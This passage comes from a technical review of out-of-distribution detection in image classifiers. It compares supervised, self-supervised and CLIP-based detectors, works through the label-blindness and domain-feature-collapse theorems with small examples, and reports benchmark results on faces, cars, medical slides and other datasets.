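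### CLIPN and captioned pictures

CLIPN builds on CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures to give each picture and its caption similar features. To classify a new picture, CLIP compares it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a pizza". CLIPN adds a second text encoder for negative statements, such as "a photo with no pizza". Its "agree to differ" score combines the results from both text encoders to estimate the probability that the picture shows none of the known classes.

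CLIPN is called a zero-shot detector because it doesn't train on the ID images. Strictly speaking, though, it still uses labels, because it needs the names of the ID classes and its pretraining captions contain the names of many objects.

With the "agree to differ" score, CLIPN beat the supervised baseline by 12 points on cars and six on foods, and lowered FPR95 to 57% on cars and 54% on foods. On faces, the same score had an AUROC of 44.2%, worse than guessing, and CLIPN's best AUROC was only 58.7%.

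Yang, Yu and Desell explain the difference by looking at CC3M, a collection of captioned pictures used to train CLIPN. Captions that mention a "BMW 3 Series" or a "Caesar salad" usually accompany pictures much like those in the car and food data sets, but captions with the word "angry" often accompany pictures without a human face, such as an angry fist. CLIPN may therefore have learned what people call angry in general without learning to recognise angry faces.

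This explanation is plausible but rests on a few example pictures. A stronger test would be to count how often each class name accompanies a suitable picture, then check whether CLIPN does better on classes with more such pictures. The choice of score also matters. On cars, CLIPN's third score, "compete to win", had an AUROC of 65.0%, below the supervised baseline. A user without OOD examples would have to choose between the scores in advance.

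A later benchmark, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), supports the idea that the right words matter. It contains 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that don't belong to any of ImageNet's thousand classes. Because they come from the same collection as the ID images, they have few of the usual signs that an image comes from a different data set.

The benchmark paper tests 21 scores on eight image networks, as well as eight zero-shot models that use captions. None had an FPR95 below 51%. One method, NegLabel, compares each image with a list of words for OOD objects. When it was given the true names of the OOD classes, its FPR95 fell to 6.0%. So the features could distinguish the images, but the detector had lacked the right words. However, a user who knew those names in advance would have little need for an OOD detector.

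### Limits of the comparison

The supervised baseline was also weak, with AUROCs of about 70% on faces and cars. Labels may help even less on other photographs of faces. When Zhang, Yao and colleagues tested two other data sets, maximum softmax probability did no better than guessing at detecting an expression held out of training. SimCLR's 55.0% is not poor by comparison, although the data and networks were different.

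One reason is that a classifier only has to learn features that separate the classes it knows. The position paper *Supervised classifiers answer the wrong questions for OOD detection* gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier, which may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other. Similarly, a classifier of facial expressions could learn to recognise smiles by the corners of the mouth and learn very little about raised eyebrows if it doesn't need them to tell the known expressions apart.

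Image size may also have affected the results. Reducing a photograph of a car to 64 by 64 pixels removes badges and other small details that distinguish one model year from the next. The loss of detail would make the task harder for the supervised network too. Resizing can't explain the results on faces, because those photographs were already only 48 by 48 pixels.

The training settings are a bigger concern. Yang, Yu and Desell took them from the original papers, which mostly reported tests on general photographs. They trained SimCLR to match randomly rotated copies of an image, which had made detection worse in Tack and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10. The training also shifted or removed colours, which could hide a useful clue in photographs of food. SimCLR had only about 6,000 car photographs to train on, and Sehwag and colleagues had found that extra unlabelled images can greatly improve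 detection.

Supervised detectors also depend on the training settings. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, another paper by Yang, Yu, Desell and others, a ResNet-50 with the same image size and detection score reached 66.4% on held-out foods, compared with 78.8% here. The later network started from ImageNet weights, trained for longer and used fewer augmentations, and a third of the classes were held out instead of a quarter. This 12-point difference is almost as large as the gap between the supervised network and SimCLR in the original test. According to *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), researchers have paid surprisingly little attention to how modern training methods affect OOD detection.

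A low AUROC also doesn't prove that the features lack the necessary information. The Mahalanobis score treats all 147 familiar car models as one cluster, and a new model could easily fall in a gap between known ones. SSD's poor result on ImageNet-O came mainly from its score, not its features. Yang, Yu and Desell conclude from the near-random results that the features probably contain little information about the class. Their use of two different distance scores strengthens that conclusion, but another score might still work better.

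### Later results, including medical images

The original experiment trained small networks from scratch, so a stronger encoder might have done better. *Domain Feature Collapse* partly tests this with DINOv2, a network Meta trained without labels on a large, varied collection of photographs. The paper covers 11 data sets, holds out a third of the classes in each and uses five random splits.

The table gives AUROCs for seven of these data sets. The first two columns use nearest-neighbour distance, one on the original DINOv2 features and the other on features from DINOv2 after further training with the class labels. The last column is for a ResNet-50 trained with labels and scored by maximum softmax probability.

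| Held-out classes | DINOv2, unchanged | DINOv2, trained further with labels | ResNet-50 with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 73.0% | 91.8% | 85.0% |
| Kidney tissue | 58.7% | 60.0% | 64.2% |
| Satellite images | 73.4% | 92.6% | 89.3% |
| Plant leaves | 81.4% | 96.0% | 95.3% |
| Butterflies | 53.0% | 72.4% | 86.3% |
| Foods | 67.5% | 69.4% | 66.4% |
| Clothing | 78.4% | 80.1% | 73.8% |

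The unchanged DINOv2 features did better than guessing on every data set, but averaged about 13 points below the ResNet-50. They did slightly better than the ResNet-50 on foods and clothing, so labelling those two data sets and training a ResNet-50 with these settings would not have improved detection.

The first two columns give the clearest evidence that further training helps, because they use the same network and the same kind of score. The AUROC rose by 19 points on colon tissue and satellite images, but by only one or two points on kidney tissue, foods and clothing. However, further training both gave the network class labels and adapted it to a new kind of image. Separating these effects would require training DINOv2 further on the same images without labels.

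The score may also partly explain the butterfly result. The paper's distance settings for DINOv2 start at the 50th nearest neighbour, but the data set has only about 37 photographs per species. If the test used those settings, the 50th neighbour of a familiar butterfly always belonged to another species, so the distance did not measure how close the butterfly was to its own species. The same problem could affect any data set with many small classes, including Stanford Cars.

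The medical results are mixed. On colon slides, training with labels clearly helped, and Mahalanobis distance raised the ResNet-50's AUROC from 85.0% to 89.3%. On kidney tissue, Mahalanobis distance lowered it from 64.2% to 58.0%, about the same as the unchanged DINOv2 features. A hospital could train a classifier on labeled kidney images and still have a detector that misses most new types of tissue.

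*Beyond the Class Subspace*, a later paper from the same group, reports similar averages on eight data sets. With Mahalanobis distance, unchanged DINOv2 features reached 62.3% on held-out classes, and a ResNet-50 trained with labels reached 72.4%. Improved training raised the ResNet-50's result to 77.6%. Even then, a threshold that caught 95% of the images from new classes also rejected 59% of the familiar ones. The paper attributes this to overlap between classes that share an imaging method and visual style.

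All three papers come from one group, so they don't amount to independent replication. Garg and Wang view unlabelled training more favourably, arguing in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection through the Lens of Model Generalization* that human labels are not essential, but they too found that true labels tend to work better on adjacent OOD data.

Whether this weakness matters depends on what the detector is for. Yang, Yu and Desell give the example of a system that only has to detect whether a patient has any disease. If it mistakes a new disease for a familiar one, the patient still gets a warning. They also mention Second World War aircraft, a category that will gain no new models, so a sufficiently complete training set would leave almost no unfamiliar classes to detect.

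## Two theories of what labels add

Detectors trained without labels barely beat guessing on held-out facial expressions and car models, but did fairly well on held-out CIFAR-10 classes. Two theories help explain the difference. Yang, Yu and Desell use information theory to prove that detection must fail under certain conditions. Du and colleagues treat the training images as a graph and work out when labels improve detection most.

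### Measuring information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a label y takes each of its values with probability p, its entropy is

$$H(y) = -\sum p \log_2 p$$

Four equally likely expressions have an entropy of 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of them. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(z;y) = H(y) - H(y \mid z)$$

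Here H(y|z) is the average uncertainty about y that remains once z is known. If features z narrow the four expressions down to two, 1 bit of uncertainty remains and I(z;y) is 1 bit. If z and y are independent, I(z;y) is zero.

Features are sufficient for a task y if the image x has nothing to add about y once z is known, written I(x;y|z) = 0. The whole image is always sufficient, so the interesting question is how little a network can keep. The information bottleneck loss expresses this trade-off:

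$$L = I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y)$$

The first term penalizes each bit of information the network keeps about the image. The second rewards each bit that helps with the task, and β sets the weight of this reward. In unlabelled training, the surrogate task takes the place of y.

### The label blindness theorem

Suppose photographs of faces differ only in which of four people they show and which of four expressions that person has, and all 16 combinations are equally likely. The surrogate task requires only the person's identity, and β is 2.

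| Features keep | Bits kept | Bits useful for the task | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expression | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Identity | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Both | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Keeping the expression as well as the identity costs 2 more bits and gains nothing, so the best features drop it.

Yang, Yu and Desell's theorem generalises this example. Suppose an input consists of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂, and the surrogate task depends only on x₁. Then any features z that are sufficient for the task and minimise the loss contain no information about x₂ (I(x₂;z) = 0).

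The proof starts from the fact that all sufficient features contain the same amount of information about the task. Their reward is therefore the same, and only the number of bits they keep can differ. Features that depend on x₂ alone can't solve the task, while those that depend on both parts can solve it but keep extra bits. The sufficient features that keep the fewest bits therefore depend on x₁ alone and drop any details of x₁ that the task doesn't need.

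Leaving a class out of the training data does not change this. If the disgusted faces are removed, 12 combinations remain, but each person still appears in a quarter of the photographs, so the expression still gives no clue to the identity. Keeping the identity takes 2 bits, and keeping both the identity and the expression takes about 3.6. Yang, Yu and Desell prove that selecting data by x₂ cannot make x₂ informative about x₁, and conclude that the features still contain no information about the label, whichever classes the training data includes.

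A disgusted face then gets exactly the same features as a happy face of the same person. Any score computed from those features has the same distribution for known and held-out expressions, so its AUROC is 50%.

### Partial dependence

In practice the surrogate task and the labels are rarely fully independent. Yang, Yu and Desell use Fano's inequality to extend the argument to features that hold a little information about the label. If e is the error rate of any method that predicts one of m labels from z, then

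$$H_b(e) + e \log_2(m-1) \ \ge\ H(y) - I(z;y)$$

where $H_b(e)$ is the entropy of an event with probability e. With four equally likely labels and no information, the error is at least 0.75, the same as guessing. Half a bit lowers the minimum to about 0.35, and one bit lowers it to about 0.19. Yang, Yu and Desell call the case where the information is close to zero approximate label blindness, and this is the condition they meant to test with held-out faces, cars and foods.

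However, the inequality limits how well a method can name the label, which is a different task from telling familiar labels from unfamiliar ones. Suppose the known expressions are happiness, sadness and anger, disgust is held out, and all four are equally common. Features that reveal only whether a face is disgusted contain 0.8 bits about the expression. A method using them would name the wrong expression half the time, but could detect disgust perfectly.

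More information about the labels doesn't guarantee better detection. Suppose the features instead distinguish happy faces, sad faces and a third group that mixes anger with disgust. They now contain 1.5 bits of information about the labels, nearly twice as much as before. But disgusted faces have the same features as the angry training faces, so a nearest-neighbour score marks them as familiar and does no better than guessing.

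### Do real networks meet the conditions?

Exact independence is unlikely for faces, since a broad smile also changes the shape of the cheeks. The problem is more basic for contrastive learning, because SimCLR matches two views of the same photograph. Both views show the same expression, so the expression is useful for the surrogate task.

Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck*, proved a result that gives conditions ruling out label blindness. If the augmentations remove no information about the label, then features of one view that keep all the information it shares with the other view must also keep everything the image reveals about the label. So if contrastive features miss the expression, either the augmentations removed information about it, for instance by cropping out the mouth, or the network did not learn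 everything the two views share.

The second explanation is plausible because matching views requires little information. In a batch of 4,096 images, each view has 8,191 possible partners, and picking the right one takes at most 13 bits. Hair, head shape and lighting might supply all of that information.

The theorem also assumes that training removes every unnecessary bit. The bottleneck loss penalises each bit the network keeps, but most training losses don't. Yang, Yu and Desell rely on earlier work for the claim that deep networks compress anyway, but that claim is disputed. Federici and colleagues point out that objectives that only maximise the information shared between views don't make a network discard the rest, so they had to add a separate penalty.

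Earlier experiments also suggest that compression is incomplete. The encoder that Chen and colleagues trained to match rotated views still held information about rotation, and in Wallace and Hariharan's tests even an untrained network's features helped identify colon tissue. The features of real networks probably keep at least a trace of most visible differences. Whether a detector can use that trace depends on how large it is compared with the other variation in the features.

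The proof by Yang, Yu and Desell further assumes a deterministic encoder, which a variational autoencoder doesn't have. This assumption turns out to be unnecessary. Federici and colleagues split the information in the features into two parts:

$$I(x;z) = I(z;y) + I(x;z \mid y)$$

The first part is useful for the task and the second is superfluous. Features that minimise the loss have no superfluous part, so they contain no information about the image beyond the answer to the surrogate task. That answer depends only on x₁, so the features contain no information about x₂, whether or not the encoder is random.

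A more serious gap is that the loss depends only on the training images. In the example with 12 combinations, an encoder could output the person's identity for every training face and a fifth code for any disgusted face. It would detect disgust perfectly, and its training loss would still be −2, the lowest possible. The conclusion therefore also requires the encoder to treat unseen expressions the way it treats those in the training images.

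This is reasonable for faces, because a network that ignores mouths in its training data will probably ignore them in new faces too. It is much less reasonable for a photograph of a frog, which may produce features unlike any face's. This helps explain how SimCLR could miss new expressions but detect CIFAR images almost perfectly. Yang, Yu and Desell also expect failure mainly where OOD inputs overlap with the ID data.

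### Reconstruction and denoising

Yang, Yu and Desell argue that the theorem covers unsupervised methods such as autoencoders and diffusion models, because these also train on a surrogate task. But an autoencoder's task is to reproduce the whole image, including the expression, so sufficient features would have to keep all 4 bits, leaving no independent part to drop. The paper does exempt objectives that allow no compression.

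A narrow code forces compression, but then the features are no longer sufficient for the task and the theorem doesn't apply. What gets lost depends on how much it affects the pixels. Suppose that leaving out the identity adds 9 to the average squared error and leaving out the expression adds 1. A code with room for only 2 bits will keep the identity and lose the expression, because the expression affects few pixels, even though the task depends on it. Federici and colleagues similarly note that stronger compression in variational autoencoders removes more information, with no guarantee that information about the label survives.

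Reconstruction detectors also use more than the features to compute their score, because they compare the output with the original image. Suppose the mouth is open by 0, 1 or 2 units in the known expressions, and the features contain only the person's identity. At best, the decoder always draws a mouth open by 1 unit, so the squared error for known expressions is 0 or 1. A held-out expression with the mouth open by 5 units gets an error of 16. The detector works because the features contain no information about the expression.

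A network that keeps enough detail to reproduce any mouth has the opposite problem, because it also reconstructs new expressions well. This could explain why the diffusion detectors did poorly on held-out expressions, so those results are weak evidence for label blindness.

### No free generalization

Label blindness builds on an earlier theorem that Federici and colleagues call "no free generalization". If features z′ keep less information about the input than features z do, there is always some label about which z contains information and z′ contains none. When z is the input itself and the input is discrete, this means that any features that discard information about the input are useless for some label that the input would help to predict.

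In the example with faces, features that keep only the identity are useless for recognising the expression, and vice versa. Yang, Yu and Desell conclude that no detector trained without labels can work for every possible set of labels. By their theorem, the features lose information about labels that are independent of the surrogate task.

The label in the proof may be an odd one, however. Suppose the inputs are equally likely to be cats, dogs and frogs, and the features record only whether the animal is a frog. These features contain some information about any label that depends only on the animal. They help to predict "cat or not", for example, because a frog is not a cat. The label in the proof would have to distinguish cats from dogs and be decided by a coin toss for frogs. That the label is odd makes little difference to a detector using these features. If its training data contained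 only cats and frogs, it would still mistake a dog for a cat.

This reasoning also applies to classifiers trained with labels. If training fully compressed their features, those features would keep only the information that separates the known classes, and could lose the information that identifies the domain as a whole.

### Images as a graph

Du and colleagues start from similarity between images instead of bits. In their graph, each point is an altered copy of a training image. The link between two copies x and x′ has a weight equal to the probability that augmentation produces both from the same original $\bar x$:

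$$w(x,x') = \mathbb{E}_{\bar x}\bigl[\,T(x \mid \bar x)\; T(x' \mid \bar x)\,\bigr]$$

Here T(x|x̄) is the probability of getting x by altering x̄. If labels are available, copies of different images from the same class are linked too:

$$w_{\text{label}}(x,x') = \phi_u\, w(x,x') + \phi_l \sum_i q_i(x)\, q_i(x')$$

where $q_i(x)$ is the average probability of getting x by altering an image of class i, and the two φ's weight the two kinds of link.

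The features come from the eigenvectors of the table of weights, after rescaling to even out the total weight at each image. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every image, and its eigenvalue is large if strongly linked images get similar numbers. A model with k features keeps the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Du and colleagues prove that minimising a certain contrastive loss gives the same features up to scaling, so a neural network can learn them without computing the whole table. Their loss is related to SimCLR's but not identical.

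Take four photographs, showing two breeds of cat indoors and outdoors. Suppose augmentation links them mainly by background:

| | Ragdoll, indoors | Ragdoll, outdoors | Sphynx, indoors | Sphynx, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ragdoll, indoors | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Ragdoll, outdoors | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Sphynx, indoors | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Sphynx, outdoors | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

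The largest eigenvalue is 1, and its eigenvector gives all four photographs the same number. The next largest is 0.8, and its eigenvector separates indoors from outdoors. The eigenvector that separates the breeds has an eigenvalue of 0.4. With k = 2, the model therefore keeps the background and drops the breed. After scaling, the indoor cats have the features (0.5, 0.45) and the outdoor cats have (0.5, −0.45).

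A new image gets its features from its links to the training images. Suppose a Scottish Fold, a third breed, is photographed indoors and looks equally like the other two breeds. Its links are 0.45 to each indoor cat and 0.05 to each outdoor cat, which gives it the features (0.5, 0.45). The known indoor cats have exactly the same features, so no score based on these features can detect it.

Now add labels, which increase the weight between photographs of the same breed by 0.5, and halve all the weights so that each row still adds up to 1. The eigenvalue for breed rises to 0.7 and the one for background falls to 0.4, so the model keeps the breed instead. Ragdolls move to (0.5, 0.42) and Sphynxes to (0.5, −0.42). The Scottish Fold shares its label links equally between the two breeds and lands at (0.5, 0), a distance of 0.42 from the nearest known cat. A nearest-neighbour score can now flag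 it. (A new breed that augmentation linked exactly as it links Ragdolls would still land on the Ragdolls.)

A dog has very weak links to all four cats, say 0.02 each. Without labels, it lands at (0.04, 0), which is 0.64 from the nearest cat. With labels, the distance is still 0.64, so labelling the cats doesn't help detect dogs.

### When labels help most

Du and colleagues measure detection by the error of the best linear classifier for separating ID features from OOD features. They prove that labels reduce an upper bound on this error by at least an amount that grows with

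$$\bigl[\,1 + \lVert A_{\text{OOD}} \rVert^2\,(2N^2 - \lVert A \rVert^2)\,\bigr]\;\lVert q \rVert^2$$

Here A contains the links among the N ID images without labels, $A_{\text{OOD}}$ contains the links between OOD and ID images, and q contains the values $q_i(x)$. Each squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. The guaranteed benefit is therefore largest under three conditions:

- The OOD images have strong links to the ID images, as in near OOD.
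- The ID images have few links to each other without labels.
- The ID images have strong connections to the labelled classes.

The second condition matters little because ‖A‖² can't exceed N after the rescaling. With 1,000 images, ‖A‖² is at most 1,000, while 2N² is 2 million, so changing how densely the ID images are linked barely affects the result.

The theorem also makes the restrictive assumption that the class labels can already be expressed as a combination of the k leading eigenvectors of the unlabelled graph. The cat example doesn't meet this assumption with k = 2, because the unlabelled model drops the breed. With k = 3, the model keeps the breed without labels, and the Scottish Fold is 0.32 from the nearest known cat. Labels increase this distance to 0.42. So the theorem covers labels strengthening a difference that the features already contain, but not labels restoring one that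 was lost.

Taken literally, the assumption also requires the eigenvalues involved to equal 1, which happens only if the unlabelled graph has no links between the classes. Few real data sets would satisfy this, so the theorem is better read as an explanation of a tendency than as a guarantee for any particular detector.

### Experiments with and without labels

Du and colleagues first simulated three classes of 40 points each. Labels reduced the error from 0.09 to zero when the OOD points had strong links to the ID points. When the links were weak, the error was zero even without labels.

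They then trained a small image network on CIFAR-100, with and without labels, using their contrastive loss. They trained a linear classifier on the network's features to separate CIFAR-100 from 300,000 random images, and tested it on other OOD sets. Labels raised the AUROC by 12.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10, the near-OOD set, and by an average of 6.06 points on five far-OOD sets, including images of house numbers, textures and places.

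This supports the prediction, but even with labels the AUROC for CIFAR-10 was only 67.7%, and the FPR95 was 91%. The linear classifier also learned from examples of outliers, which an unlabelled detector doesn't have. A further experiment avoids the need for outlier examples by using nearest-neighbour distance on the same kind of features. The table gives its AUROCs with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset.

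| OOD set | Without labels | With labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 93.9% | 86.3% | −7.5 |
| Textures | 61.7% | 81.1% | +19.4 |
| Places | 70.7% | 85.3% | +14.6 |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 57.9% | 85.9% | +28.0 |
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 75.5% | 83.2% | +7.7 |
| CIFAR-10 (near) | 58.6% | 74.3% | +15.7 |

Here, with a score that a real detector could use, the benefit of labels depends much less on whether the OOD data is near or far. The far sets gained 12.4 points on average, and the largest gain was on one of them. Labels improved most results, but they made house numbers harder to detect, which the theory doesn't predict. With CIFAR-10 as ID, the gains were 9.0 points for CIFAR-100 and 7.8 on average for the far sets.

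Du and colleagues also checked whether labels help more when the ID images have fewer links. As they extended training from 40 to 240 passes through the data, the measured links weakened and the reduction in error due to labels grew from 0.01 to 0.09. But longer training changes many other properties of a network, so this supports the theorem only loosely.

### Total failure or gradual loss

The two theories agree that the features a network learns without labels depend on its training task, and that labels should matter most for new classes that resemble the known ones. They disagree about how badly a detector trained without labels can fail. Yang, Yu and Desell predict complete failure if the training task is independent of the labels, while Du and colleagues predict only that labels will improve detection to varying degrees.

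The graph can also represent complete failure. In the example of four people with four expressions, this happens if augmentation links each photograph equally to all four expressions of the same person, and to nobody else. The graph then splits into four pieces, one for each person. Four eigenvectors have an eigenvalue of 1, and they describe only identity. All the others, including every eigenvector that describes expression, have an eigenvalue of 0, so allowing the model more features would not recover the expression. Du and colleagues' theorem excludes this case by assuming that the labels are already present in the leading eigenvectors.

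Real augmentations rarely turn a smile into a scowl, so most unlabelled features probably fall between these extremes. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, for example, nearest-neighbour distance without labels separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of only 58.6%, which could easily be mistaken for label blindness. But when Du and colleagues trained the linear classifier on some of the CIFAR-10 images, also without class labels, it reached 85.9% on the rest. The features contained much of the difference between the two data sets, but the distance score did not capture it. The same may have happened with the held-out facial expressions.

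## Single-domain data and features pretrained on broad data

Training with class labels teaches a network to keep features that differ between classes. The appearance shared by all colon slides doesn't help distinguish one colon tissue from another, so a classifier trained only on colon slides might discard the features that distinguish a slide from a chest X-ray. Yang, Kar and colleagues call this domain feature collapse and argue that it is inevitable when all the training data comes from one domain.

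They tested it on a collection of 11 data sets that they named Domain Bench. The data sets cover colon tissue, kidney tissue, satellite images, plant leaves, butterflies, foods, clothing, playing cards, waste, rocks and yoga poses. The in-domain OOD images came from held-out classes, and the out-of-domain images came from eight other data sets, including handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and chest X-rays.

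The table gives average FPR95 for ten of the data sets, excluding rocks, which behaved differently. FPR95 here is OpenOOD's reversed version, which measures the share of ID images that the detector wrongly rejects. The classifier is a ResNet-50 initialized with ImageNet weights. ReAct caps unusually large feature values before computing a confidence score.

| Detector | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
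|---|---|---|
| Unchanged DINOv2, nearest neighbours | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| Classifier, maximum softmax probability | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Classifier, ReAct | 71.9% | 47.7% |
| Classifier, nearest neighbours | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Classifier, Mahalanobis distance | 59.9% | 16.2% |

DINOv2 detects images from other domains almost perfectly, far better than the classifier's softmax score, but it does poorly on new classes, where the softmax score is better. When satellite images were the in-distribution data, the softmax score did better on held-out types of land (41.3%, lower is better) than on unrelated pictures (49.8%).

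The paper's abstract gives an FPR95 of 53% for medical models tested on MNIST digits, but in its tables 53.0% is the colon classifier's average over all eight out-of-domain sets. That classifier's FPR95 is 38.2% on MNIST, and on the other sets it ranges from 3.3% for chest X-rays to 96.1% for textures.

### The collapse theorem

The theorem is close to the label blindness theorem, with the class label in place of the surrogate task. An image has two independent parts, the domain features $x_d$ and the class features $x_y$. Suppose the features z are sufficient for predicting the class and minimise the information bottleneck loss. Then

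$$I(x_d; z) = 0$$

The proof follows the same steps. Recording $x_d$ uses extra bits but doesn't help predict the class, so the best features drop it. Yang, Kar and colleagues give the example of Barney, a purple cartoon character. A classifier might label him a dinosaur because it ignores his colour.

They also use the theorem to explain why standard benchmarks missed the problem. ImageNet's classes span many domains, so differences between domains help predict the class, and the network keeps information about them.

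### When the domain never varies

Mutual information describes how two quantities vary together over a distribution, here the training data. In single-domain training, the domain label never changes, so its entropy is zero and its mutual information with z is zero for every encoder, including one that copies the entire image. A value of zero therefore doesn't mean that the encoder has lost information.

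Suppose every training slide is pink and shows one of two equally common tissues, with round cells or long ones. With β = 2, each of these encoders keeps one useful bit and reaches the lowest possible loss, −1:

| Encoder's output | Output for a grey X-ray with round shapes |
|---|---|
| Shape | Same as for a slide with round cells |
| Shape if the image is pink, otherwise a third code | The third code |
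| Shape and colour | A combination absent from the training data |

The first encoder can't detect the X-ray, while the other two detect it perfectly. All three have the same training loss, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer the first.

The proof excludes quantities with zero entropy, so $x_d$ has to vary within the domain even though the domain label doesn't. Suppose half the slides are pale pink and half are dark pink. Recording the shade uses another bit and raises the loss to 0, so the best encoder drops it. But this result only concerns shades of pink. The encoder could still have a separate code for grey without raising the loss, because no training image is grey.

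The label blindness theorem has the same gap, but a new facial expression is at least similar to the training data, while an X-ray is nothing like a colon slide. The theory predicts failure on X-rays only if we also assume that a network that ignores small differences within its domain will ignore large differences between domains. That may often be true of trained networks, but only experiments can establish it.

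### Lost features or a poor score

Scoring the same classifier with Mahalanobis distance instead of maximum softmax probability lowers the out-of-domain FPR95 from 38.9% to 16.2%. For kidney tissue, the rate falls from 76.6% to 3.8%. No score can recover information that the features lack, so the kidney classifier's features must have kept most of what distinguishes its slides from other images.

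Yang, Kar and colleagues use Fano's inequality to argue that good detection proves the features contain a certain amount of information about the domain, though they don't claim to have measured the mutual information. They accept that poor detection doesn't prove the features lack this information, because the score may use it badly. The best-performing score should therefore be given the most weight, and for kidney tissue it shows very little collapse.

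Their experiment with DINOv2 is better evidence for collapse because it keeps the network and the type of score the same. Further training with class labels raised the out-of-domain FPR95 of nearest-neighbour distance from 0.9% to 25.4%. The increase varied widely by dataset, though. FPR95 rose from 0.0% to 1.6% on colon tissue and from 0.0% to 48.7% on butterflies. The butterfly set has 2,786 images in 75 classes, and the colon set has about 90,000 in nine. The theorem applies equally to both, so something else must matter a great deal, perhaps the amount of data per class.

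A softmax score can also fail when the features cannot have collapsed. In *MaRS*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) froze a pretrained image encoder and trained only a linear classifier on its features to tell dividing cells from other cells. They tested it on cell images from unrelated medical applications. The classifier's maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 62.7%, while nearest-neighbour distance on the same features reached 99.95%. The classifier uses only the directions that separate its two classes, so it misses other differences that the full features contain.

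### The domain filter

Yang, Kar and colleagues' remedy uses two sets of features, one for each task:

1. Compute the test image's DINOv2 features and measure the distance to its 50th nearest training image.
2. Flag the image as OOD if this distance exceeds the 99th percentile of the same distance for training images.
3. Otherwise, compute an ordinary OOD score from the classifier and flag the image if that score exceeds a second threshold.

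On colon tissue, adding the filter to ReAct cut the average out-of-domain FPR95 from 61.2% to 0.7%, while the in-domain figure rose slightly, from 39.0% to 40.6%. Across the ten data sets, the filter lowered the average out-of-domain FPR95 from 47.7% to 4.1% for ReAct and from 25.8% to 2.5% for nearest-neighbour distance. With nearest-neighbour distance, it helped on every data set and in every random split.

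The filter sometimes makes it harder to detect new classes. On satellite images, ReAct's in-domain FPR95 rose from 55.5% to 65.2%. With the DINOv2 network trained further on playing cards, the in-domain FPR95 of nearest-neighbour distance rose from 69.7% to 82.6%.

Adding the filter to Mahalanobis distance lowered the out-of-domain FPR95 only to 11.8%. This is hard to reconcile with the procedure, because the first stage should flag the same images whichever score follows it. It could happen if flagged images received a fixed score and some unflagged ID images had higher Mahalanobis scores.

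Yang, Kar and colleagues treat the filter's success as strong evidence for their theory. Its success shows that DINOv2 features separate these domains, but the filter would work just as well if the classifier's features had never collapsed. A direct test would be to train the same network once on a single domain and once on several, then compare how much information about the domain each network's features contain.

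DINOv2 may also have trained on pictures much like the OOD images. To address this, the benchmark includes chest X-rays, which the filter's nearest-neighbour score separated from colon slides with an FPR95 of 0.1%. But this pair was easy to separate, since the softmax score already had an FPR95 of 3.3%. Slides of a neighbouring organ with the same stain would have been a much harder test, and a pathology laboratory is more likely to confuse those with colon slides.

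### Why the filter fails on rocks

On rocks, the filter lowered the out-of-domain FPR95 of nearest-neighbour distance only from 61.8% to 52.5%. The data set has close-ups of minerals, but also landscapes with rock formations and a kitchen with a marble countertop. Such outliers are far from the other training images, so they raise the 99th percentile, which is the filter's threshold. It was about 1.78 for rocks, compared with 1.08 for foods and 0.47 for colon tissue, and many unrelated pictures fell below it.

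The DINOv2 features themselves were adequate. Used alone, with a threshold that caught 95% of the out-of-domain images, they rejected only 6.6% of the familiar rocks. The filter's threshold rejects about 1% of the familiar rocks, which makes it too high to catch 95% of the out-of-domain images. When Yang, Kar and colleagues lowered it to the 98th percentile, FPR95 fell to 27.9%.

Raising the percentile to 99.9 also worsened detection on the other data sets, increasing their average out-of-domain FPR95 from 2.5% to 7.7%. Yoga poses, photographs from the internet with varied backgrounds, were also difficult, with an FPR95 of 11.4% even at the usual threshold. Users can look for this problem without OOD examples by inspecting the training images with the largest distances, where a marble countertop would be easy to spot.

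### Would an auxiliary loss be enough?

Yang, Kar and colleagues doubt that an auxiliary loss is enough to preserve domain features, even if it gives the classifier a second task that needs them. They argue that a task that suits one domain may be useless or harmful in another, for instance where orientation matters for a diagnosis. They also expect the classification loss to dominate when the two tasks conflict, and see no guarantee that domain features will survive when both tasks share one set of features.

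The first point has some support, since rotation predictors solved their task on colon slides without learning much about the tissue. The second depends on the weight of the auxiliary loss, which they didn't vary.

Their only experiment used a ResNet-50 trained with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls together the features of images of the same class. With nearest-neighbour distance, this network's out-of-domain FPR95 was 32.9%, worse than the ordinary classifier's 25.8%. But the contrastive loss replaces the classification loss instead of adding to it, and it uses the same labels, so it does no more than the classification loss to make the network keep domain features.

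The contrastive network also started from random weights, while the other two started from pretrained ones. On kidney tissue with Mahalanobis distance, its out-of-domain FPR95 was 64.4%, compared with 3.8% for the ordinary classifier. Either the loss or the lack of pretraining could explain this difference.

The theorem suggests that a suitable auxiliary task would help. In the example with pale and dark slides, suppose the network must also predict the shade. Keeping both shape and shade then uses two bits, both useful, for a loss of −2. Dropping the shade gives a loss of −1, so the features that minimize the loss keep it. An auxiliary task can therefore preserve domain features if it depends on them, but this still doesn't determine how the network responds to other domains.

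Hendrycks and colleagues greatly improved a CIFAR-10 classifier's detection of house numbers as out-of-distribution inputs by adding rotation prediction. But CIFAR-10 covers several domains, and Yang, Kar and colleagues didn't try rotation prediction on their single-domain data.

They also argue that autoencoders, contrastive learning and diffusion models may keep domain information but will miss new classes. They ran none of these detectors on Domain Bench. The evidence for the claim about new classes comes from the earlier tests with held-out faces, cars and foods.

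### How pretrained encoders compare

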